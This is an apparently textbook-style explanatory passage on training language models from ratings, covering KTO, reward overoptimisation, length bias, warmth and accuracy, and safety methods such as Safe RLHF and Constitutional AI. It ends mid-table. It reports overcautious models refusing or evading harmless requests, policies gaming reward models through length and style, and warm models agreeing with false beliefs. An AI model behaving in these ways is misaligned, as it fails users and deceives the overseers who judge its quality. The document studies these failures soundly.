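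Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels usually come without a second answer to compare. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, replaces the missing answer with a reference point:

s = β × [log(policy probability ÷ starting probability) − average drift]

The average drift is the policy's KL over the training prompts. KTO turns s into a number between 0 and 1 using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 1 minus that number for an answer with a thumbs-up and the number itself for an answer with a thumbs-down, so training makes the first kind of answer more probable and the second kind less probable. If β is 0.5 and the expression in brackets is 1, s is 0.5 and the curve gives 0.62. The loss is then 0.38 for a thumbs-up and 0.62 for a thumbs-down.

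KTO also lets the developer weight the two kinds of label differently. If users leave 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, giving each thumbs-down nine times the weight keeps approval from dominating the training. Weighting cannot correct for who chooses to click, or for users who approve of a wrong answer. In Li's study, KTO did slightly better than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and somewhat worse at 7 billion. Neither Li nor Karouzos and colleagues tested KTO on real users' clicks.

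### When a higher reward means a worse answer

All these methods can over-optimise. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, was the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

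The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of KL:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-N reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers would reduce the gold score to 0.75, even though the chosen answers would score higher on the proxy.

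The researchers proposed the best-of-N formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and those trained on more data were over-optimised less, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was hardly better than guessing. A larger policy started from a higher score but did not over-optimise more. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same gain, so a safe amount of KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe amount for the other.

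Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the reward model makes random errors, so picking the answer with the highest score partly selects for answers it has overrated. This makes the real gain smaller than the predicted one, but under simple assumptions it would not make answers worse. Second, some answers are unlike any in the reward model's training data, and this probably causes the eventual fall in quality. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after extra words have stopped helping.

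Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score the policy could reach at a given amount of drift. It had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings. Their experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes, because it treats the gold model as always right. With human ratings, quality could start to fall sooner than the gold score does.

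Overoptimization also affects DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not stop quality from declining.

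*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. It derives a limit on the real gain that is proportional to the square root of either KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Under this rule, doubling the data supports only about 0.7 more KL. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak scores fitted the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves imply sharply diminishing returns from more data. The tests used best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, with no human ratings or actual policy training.

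### Deciding when to stop

In practice, a developer has no gold model. Bai and colleagues instead split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other only to check it. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the training model's errors. Larger reward models were less prone to this.

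The two models can agree even when the policy has stopped improving, because both learned from the same raters and may share their errors. Human comparisons are a stronger check. Bai and colleagues saved snapshots of the policy during training and had raters compare them. The raters preferred the trained policies, but the size of the improvement didn't match the reward model's prediction.

A reasonable procedure is to save snapshots regularly, plot their scores from a second reward model against KL, and send a few from around the point where the curve flattens to raters. The developer then keeps the earliest snapshot that raters like as much as any later one. Detecting small differences takes many ratings. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a 52% win rate is no reason to keep training. Reading the answers also helps, because steadily increasing length,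 stock phrases and the same cautious reply to very different questions are common signs that training has gone too far.

Instead of stopping, a developer can collect new comparisons and update the reward model, as Anthropic did. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds in each round, splitting the same total drift across k rounds raises the final score by an amount proportional to log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it assumes that each new reward model is as reliable as the last.

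### Lost abilities and less variety

To reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax, the loss of ability described earlier, OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. This adds a term to the objective:

average reward − β × KL + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

The coefficient γ sets how much weight training gives to predicting ordinary text well. With this term added, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but remained behind on reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β instead, but this cut the reward significantly and never fully restored reading comprehension, even when they measured drift from GPT-3 itself. Penalizing drift on customers' prompts evidently does not protect every other skill.

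This loss does not always happen. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues did not mix in pretraining text, and their small models got worse on standard tests. But their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no examples in the prompt, and about as well when given some. In Li's 2026 experiments, the average score on three general tests changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters. That training was short and covered only mathematics, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a developer retrains a model's whole manner of answering.

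Training on ratings also tends to make a model's answers more alike, because the ideal solution can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose ten equally good answers each start with a probability of 10%, and a quirk of the reward model gives one of them an extra 0.2 points. With β = 0.1, that answer's probability rises to 45%.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this by generating 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and measuring how much their meanings differed. The score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.24 after DPO. It fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 when they used DPO and similar methods on artificial comparisons, in which a larger model had written every preferred answer. PPO and GRPO kept more variety on the same data, with scores of 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of summaries from models trained on the artificial data followed one template beginning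 with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The automatic judge still gave these models some of the highest win rates because it evaluated each summary separately.

Less variety may do no harm when a question has one right answer, but it matters more for stories and brainstorming, where users want different ideas. It also weakens best-of-N, because choosing among 16 nearly identical answers gains little. A larger β or an earlier stop preserves more variety but lowers the reward. Developers who care about variety have to measure it separately, by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

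## Helpfulness and politeness

Models learn helpfulness and politeness from ratings more readily than other traits because a rater can mostly judge them just by reading the answer, for example by seeing that it ignored a request for two paragraphs or insulted the user. People even agree fairly well about empathy when they compare answers. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), three to five people scored each answer for empathy from 1 to 5. The scores varied widely from person to person, but people tended to agree on which of two answers to the same question was more empathetic.

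Helpfulness is only partly visible, however. A rater can see that a recipe is clear, but not that the cake will rise.

### Early results

OpenAI's raters found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues also had both models continue passages from a public toxicity test, many of them already toxic. When they asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the two were about equally toxic, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The model had apparently learned from the ratings to follow instructions about tone more than to be courteous, which fits OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first in training.

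InstructGPT showed no significant gain on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences that differ in, for example, a person's gender. One likely reason is that raters judge answers to one prompt at a time, while this kind of bias shows only across many prompts. A rater who reads one story about a female nurse can't tell that the model makes the nurse a woman in 95% of its stories. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found that training on ratings made their model's language about all racial and religious groups more positive, but the model was still more positive about some groups than others.

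Anthropic also hired professional writers to write conversations in which an assistant gives high-quality, helpful and honest replies. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues urged caution, because the result might not hold for real-world tasks and nobody had deliberately tried to make the model fail. Anthropic had also trained the model to produce replies that crowdworkers like, so their slight preference for its replies is weak evidence that it wrote better than professionals.

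### Courtesy, warmth, deference and praise

"Politeness" can cover several qualities, and developers may want more of some than others. Suppose a user writes, "I think England won Euro 2024." The replies below are invented, and the last column is based on the instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier.

| Quality | Example | Do developers ask raters to reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | "Spain won that final, and England were runners-up." | Yes, including when the model refuses a request |
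| Warmth | "That one must still hurt! Sadly, it was Spain." | Partly, as kindness or friendliness |
| Deference | "You may well be right, though some sources say Spain." | No |
| Praise | "Great point, you clearly know your football!" | No |

A correction is just as clear without an insult, so the user loses nothing when the model is courteous. Deference makes the correction less clear, and praise can make it easy to miss. The most serious form of deference is agreeing with a false belief, which a later section covers as a separate failure.

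Instructions to raters can also make a model show more of a quality than the developer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged so much partly because OpenAI had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

Training on ratings can also teach a model qualities that nobody asked raters to reward, because raters tend to choose answers that have them. Some of the best public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer by whatever standards they like. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a Google model to classify the tone of the answers. Very positive answers (enthusiastic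 and highly encouraging ones) beat neutral answers 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, possibly because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

Cheerful answers may also be longer or better, and these win rates do not adjust for such differences. When the researchers estimated the effects together, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and emojis had almost none.

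### Why longer answers win

Length is the best-studied surface feature that raises ratings. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data, and reinforcement learning made the answers longer each time. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band had to come from something other than length.

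They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length scores 1, while one of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Preference data | Average length, before → after normal training | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
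|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: general questions, human comparisons | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange: technical questions, users' votes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: conversations, artificial preferences | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. But the win rates come from language models that simulate human raters, and these models may themselves rate long answers higher. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, found that the preferences of such models do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

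The judges' preference for longer answers cannot be the whole explanation, though. On the WebGPT questions, Singhal and colleagues also picked the longest of eight answers from the original model. These answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

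The reward model favored long answers much more strongly than the human ratings it was trained on. People preferred the longer answer in only 56% of WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most of the comparisons were hard for the reward model to learn from, and the easy ones tended to be those in which people had preferred the longer answer. Reward models have improved a great deal since, as the RM-Bench results described earlier show, so these figures illustrate how training can amplify a small bias but don't estimate the size of the effect in current systems.

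### Correcting for length and style

A developer can correct for length during reinforcement learning, in the preference data or when comparing finished models. Singhal and colleagues tried the first with a penalty:

adjusted reward = reward + (1 − length ÷ N) × σ

N is the length the developer does not want to exceed, and σ is the typical spread of rewards. If N is 200 and σ is 0.5, an answer of 100 tokens gains 0.25 points and one of 300 loses 0.25. With this adjustment, the reward failed to rise during training on two of the three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but lost to those from normal training 56% of the time.

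Changing the data worked better in some cases, though no single correction worked on all three datasets. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. With the Stack Exchange data, this produced answers of 148 tokens that beat the normally trained model's 57% of the time. With WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers also tried adding artificial pairs in which an answer to the question asked beats an answer to a different question. For WebGPT, this cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 139 with almost no loss in win rate.

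Chatbot Arena corrects its rankings instead. It normally estimates each model's strength from visitors' votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site added style to the calculation:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × style difference

The calculation estimates both the strengths and the coefficient c from the votes. The style difference for length is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, then put on a standard scale. Before scaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02. LMSYS treated headings, lists and bold text in the same way. The coefficient for length was 0.249, eight times the next largest, which was for lists.

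With these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. AlpacaEval, an automatic test, uses a similar correction for length, in which an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one.

Such adjustments can remove real differences in quality. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the calculation may attribute the improvement to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. The adjustments can also miss other influences on votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* noted the model's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. The adjustments don't account for refusals, which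 are not one of the style features. Correcting the ranking also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on them still has to deal with the bias.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model. In its launch statement, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it had released (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the ranking and changed their policies.

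According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the published comparisons showed an experimental model that wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. Chen and colleagues found that this model dropped in the ranking once they controlled for style and tone. The released version placed 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

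Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". The case shows that a developer can tune a model for visitors' votes, but we can't tell how much of the difference was due to style, because Meta may have changed other things too.

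### What warmth costs in accuracy

Warmth may do more harm than long answers and lists, which mainly waste a reader's time. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They instructed it to write like the user's closest friend, validate feelings and keep every fact unchanged (the prompt is in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). They then fine-tuned each model to imitate the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models came across as warmer.

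The team asked the original and warm models questions with known answers. Errors increased on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| MedQA: medical questions | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo: conspiracy theories and other false stories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 4.9 |

Training models to be warm raised their error rates on plain questions by an average of 7.4 points, from original rates that ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's summary gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, but that is not the average for plain questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026),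 gives an example in which most models dismiss the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warm model calls it "an interesting response".

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning concise, direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, the average effect fell only to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

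The experiment did not use ratings, so it shows how warmth can affect a model, but not whether raters cause that effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, or that the models learned from human writing that kind people avoid contradicting others. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) offers some support for a link between warmth and sycophancy. It changed a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, and found that the adjustments for the two traits overlapped. Making the model less sycophantic also made it less warm.

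### Is warmth itself to blame?

Shi and colleagues argue that Ibrahim's team blamed warmth for damage that came largely from the training data. They repeated the experiment on three models with about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 conversations from the same source, and added a version that kept the original replies. A third version varied the tone with the subject. The table shows the average change in their models' scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which Ibrahim's team had also used.

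| Model | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −4.3 points | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |

Accuracy fell about as much without any added warmth. This seriously challenges the original result for small models, but it does not explain why the cold models in the Oxford study kept their accuracy. Those models were much larger and trained on about a tenth as many conversations, so the training probably disrupted them less. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of two of the tests, which give a model less room to soften an answer than the open questions used at Oxford. Nobody has yet published a comparison in which large models train on the unaltered replies.

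Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against uniform warmth. With a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, the loss of accuracy mostly disappeared, even with warm replies. But on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, the uniformly warm models scored lower than those with a varied tone in all six comparisons. In a preliminary experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly. The model became more empathetic, but worse at recalling facts and less honest. Of these tests, this one is the closest to training on ratings, although it was a single run on one small model.

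### Matching tone to the request

Shi and colleagues tried using prompts alone to limit a model's warmth to situations where it helps. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm at all times cut its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional messages and directness on factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested. But prompts were unreliable across models. The constant-warmth prompt halved Llama's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions encouraged the model to reason.

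Many real messages contain both a feeling and a question. Adding expressions of emotion to medical questions lowered the original Llama's accuracy from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering, which looks considerate but doesn't help someone who wanted to know about a drug.

A model can also be too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved reassurance or agreement. Prompting the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all of them, but also made them withhold warranted support. About half of these new failures were severe. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate even without that prompt, but failed to give deserved support in 26% of cases, more than any other model. Raters therefore need examples of both errors,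 or their ratings may teach a model to withhold deserved support along with flattery.

They also need to know the users' language and customs. Shi and colleagues trained and checked their automatic judges of empathy mainly on English text, and warn that these judges may not work for other languages or cultures. Developers should compare a judge's ratings with those of local raters before using it elsewhere.

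## Safety

Most conversations with a chat model involve nothing dangerous, so ratings of ordinary answers teach it little about the few requests that could do harm. Developers have to collect data on those requests deliberately. Training on that data can make the model refuse too often, because refusing is the easiest way to be harmless.

### Red-teaming comparisons

Developers gather harmlessness data mainly through red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked raters to seek the model's help with a harmful plan, such as a bank robbery, or to draw out toxic language, and to pick the worse of two replies at each turn. Anthropic warned raters that they might see upsetting material and let them switch to the helpfulness task. The first phase produced 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. Later phases added only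 2,000 more harmlessness comparisons.

Anthropic had raters pick the worse reply to find out how badly its models could behave. In an early version of the task, raters had to provoke the model and then choose the less harmful reply. Some found this confusing and made mistakes.

Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, however, the data contained few good responses to harmful requests. The model learned what to avoid but very little about how to refuse well. "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be, so a model that has learned to recognise dangerous-sounding requests can earn a high score with it. Many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

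Bai and colleagues would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps persuades the user to drop it. They advised other developers to have raters choose the best reply instead of the worst.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance on the other kind, but training on both largely solved the problem. Larger models were less sensitive to the balance between the two. When Anthropic gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones.

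Even with a reward model that handles both traits, the policy can become evasive. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's policy soon reached harmlessness scores near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Anthropic partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. But the data mix controls the balance between the two traits only indirectly, and later methods gave developers more direct control.

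### Two reward models: Llama 2

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, and the safety model learned mainly from red-teaming. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters wrote prompts they thought would produce unsafe answers, then chose the safer of two answers. The guidelines described a good answer as one that deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks and then adds more information if possible. Raters therefore had a standard for a good refusal, which Anthropic's task had lacked.

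Meta's raters chose the answer they preferred from each pair and recorded whether each was safe. Only the chosen answer was safe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47% and neither was in 35%. Meta left out any pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

The safety and helpfulness models were only moderately specialised, partly because Meta also trained each on some data of the other kind. On safety comparisons, the safety model chose correctly 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Where raters had called one answer "significantly better", those figures rose to 94.3% and 89.9%. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model chose correctly 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

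Meta combined the two scores with a simple rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose an answer to a cooking question scores 0.80 for safety and 0.60 for helpfulness. Its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.60. If its safety score were 0.10, which is below the safety threshold, its reward would be 0.10, however helpful it was. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. Helpfulness also doesn't count toward the reward on risky prompts, so the rule does little to discourage unhelpful refusals unless the safety model gives them low scores.

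Meta tested whether safety training made the model less useful by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples in the training data and gradually increasing the number of safety examples to 100,000. The average safety score rose, and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the averages didn't show that the model also refused more harmless requests.

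### A limit on harm: Safe RLHF

A fixed rule or weight cannot adjust to what the policy learns during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated safety as a constraint that the policy must meet while maximising helpfulness.

In one study, raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the questions helped raters answer more consistently. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

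An ordinary reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model was trained on the safety data. The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry loss with the more harmful answer as the winner. An extra term in the loss pushes the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, so the cost has a meaningful zero point, unlike an ordinary reward.

Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays within a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the combined objective, called a Lagrangian, in a compact form:

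average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts against an answer. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5, the dangerous answer scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the safe one 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so training favours the dangerous answer. With λ = 1, they score 1 and 2, so training favours the safe one.

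The training program adjusts λ as it goes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, updates it as follows:

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × old λ × excess cost

The excess cost is the average cost minus the limit, and α sets how fast λ changes. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the excess is 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05. When the average cost falls below the limit, the excess is negative and λ falls, which shifts the emphasis of training back toward helpfulness.

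Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On a set of mostly risky prompts, raters judged 53.1% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. They also found the final model more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100, but in GPT-4's evaluations none of them combined helpfulness and harmlessness as well. The starting model had hardly any safety training, so the large drop does not show how much the method would improve a modern model.

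The limit applies to the average answer, so many very safe answers can make up for a few dangerous ones. The researchers wanted every answer to meet the limit, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets its limit, and SafeDPO, which does not use reinforcement learning.

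### AI feedback from written principles

Llama 2 and Safe RLHF depend on people to judge large numbers of harmful answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses people's judgements for helpfulness but a model's for harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Constitutional AI* that their earlier assistant had become evasive because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced the harmlessness ratings with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. One is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

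The first stage teaches the model by having it correct itself:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt, often harmfully.
2. The program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, for a total of four revisions.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

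In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly selected principle. Anthropic combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning as usual. Training the reward model on the judging model's probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one answer was less harmful, worked better than training it on yes/no verdicts.

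Raters found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm ratings, about as helpful, and rarely evasive. But Anthropic had also changed its instructions to raters. It now told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, whereas earlier raters had compared replies only on harm. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from judging the older models by a standard they weren't trained for. A fairer comparison would have used models trained on human ratings collected under the new instructions.

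Models trained for too long on AI feedback also became over-optimised. They were harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage this seemed to help. Changing a sentence and generating new comparisons is much more practical than collecting new ratings. The drawback is that, with a phrase like "less harmful", what counts as harm depends on the judging model.

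### Rules for each kind of request

OpenAI's rule-based rewards leave less open to interpretation by the judging model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) begin *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* with problems in their human ratings. When users asked about self-harm, for example, some raters favoured answers with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake usually means relabelling the data.

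The team first wrote a policy that sorts requests into three groups: those the model should answer, those it should briefly refuse, and those that need a more sympathetic refusal, such as requests for methods of self-harm. They then broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the helpfulness reward:

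total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

As an invented example, suppose a request calls for a refusal. The helpfulness model scores dangerous instructions at 2.0 and two refusals, one polite and one judgemental, at 0.6 each. The rules subtract 3 for complying, add 1 for refusing and subtract 1 for judgemental language. If the grader is certain about every statement, the totals are −1.0 for the instructions, 1.6 for the polite refusal and 0.6 for the judgemental one. In practice, a program fits the weights to artificial examples so that better answers score at least one point higher than worse ones, where possible. There are so few weights that a laptop can do this in minutes.

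People labelled only 518 answers for this system, all to test and improve the grader's instructions, whereas DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations for its rule-based model, Sparrow. However, the grader has to be a capable model. OpenAI's largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and its smallest only 43.8%.

Researchers on the team then compared three versions of a large model without knowing which was which.

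| Source of safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness ratings | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages into an average that gives more weight to the lower one. Rule-based rewards scored highest on F1, but only because it counts a needless refusal as heavily as a harmful answer. A developer who worries more about harmful answers might choose the model trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, 99.8% of that model's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 69.3% for the model without safety training.

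The human ratings may also have had a fixable flaw. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of raters giving needless refusals low scores. Mu and colleagues added more such examples, which partly fixed the problem. Their comparison is better evidence that safety ratings need to be balanced carefully than that people cannot provide them.

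Training on helpfulness ratings alone also made the model somewhat safer than supervised fine-tuning did. Mu and colleagues suggest that these ratings encouraged politeness and polite answers tend to be safer. Raters still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons, and people wrote the policy.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

The rules above still start with whether to refuse a request, which works badly for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

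For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore trained the model on the safety of its answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to choose between answering fully, giving general information without operational detail, and refusing politely with a reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scored each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scored its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

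reward = helpfulness × safety

The table applies this formula to invented scores for a request with both safe and dangerous uses.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
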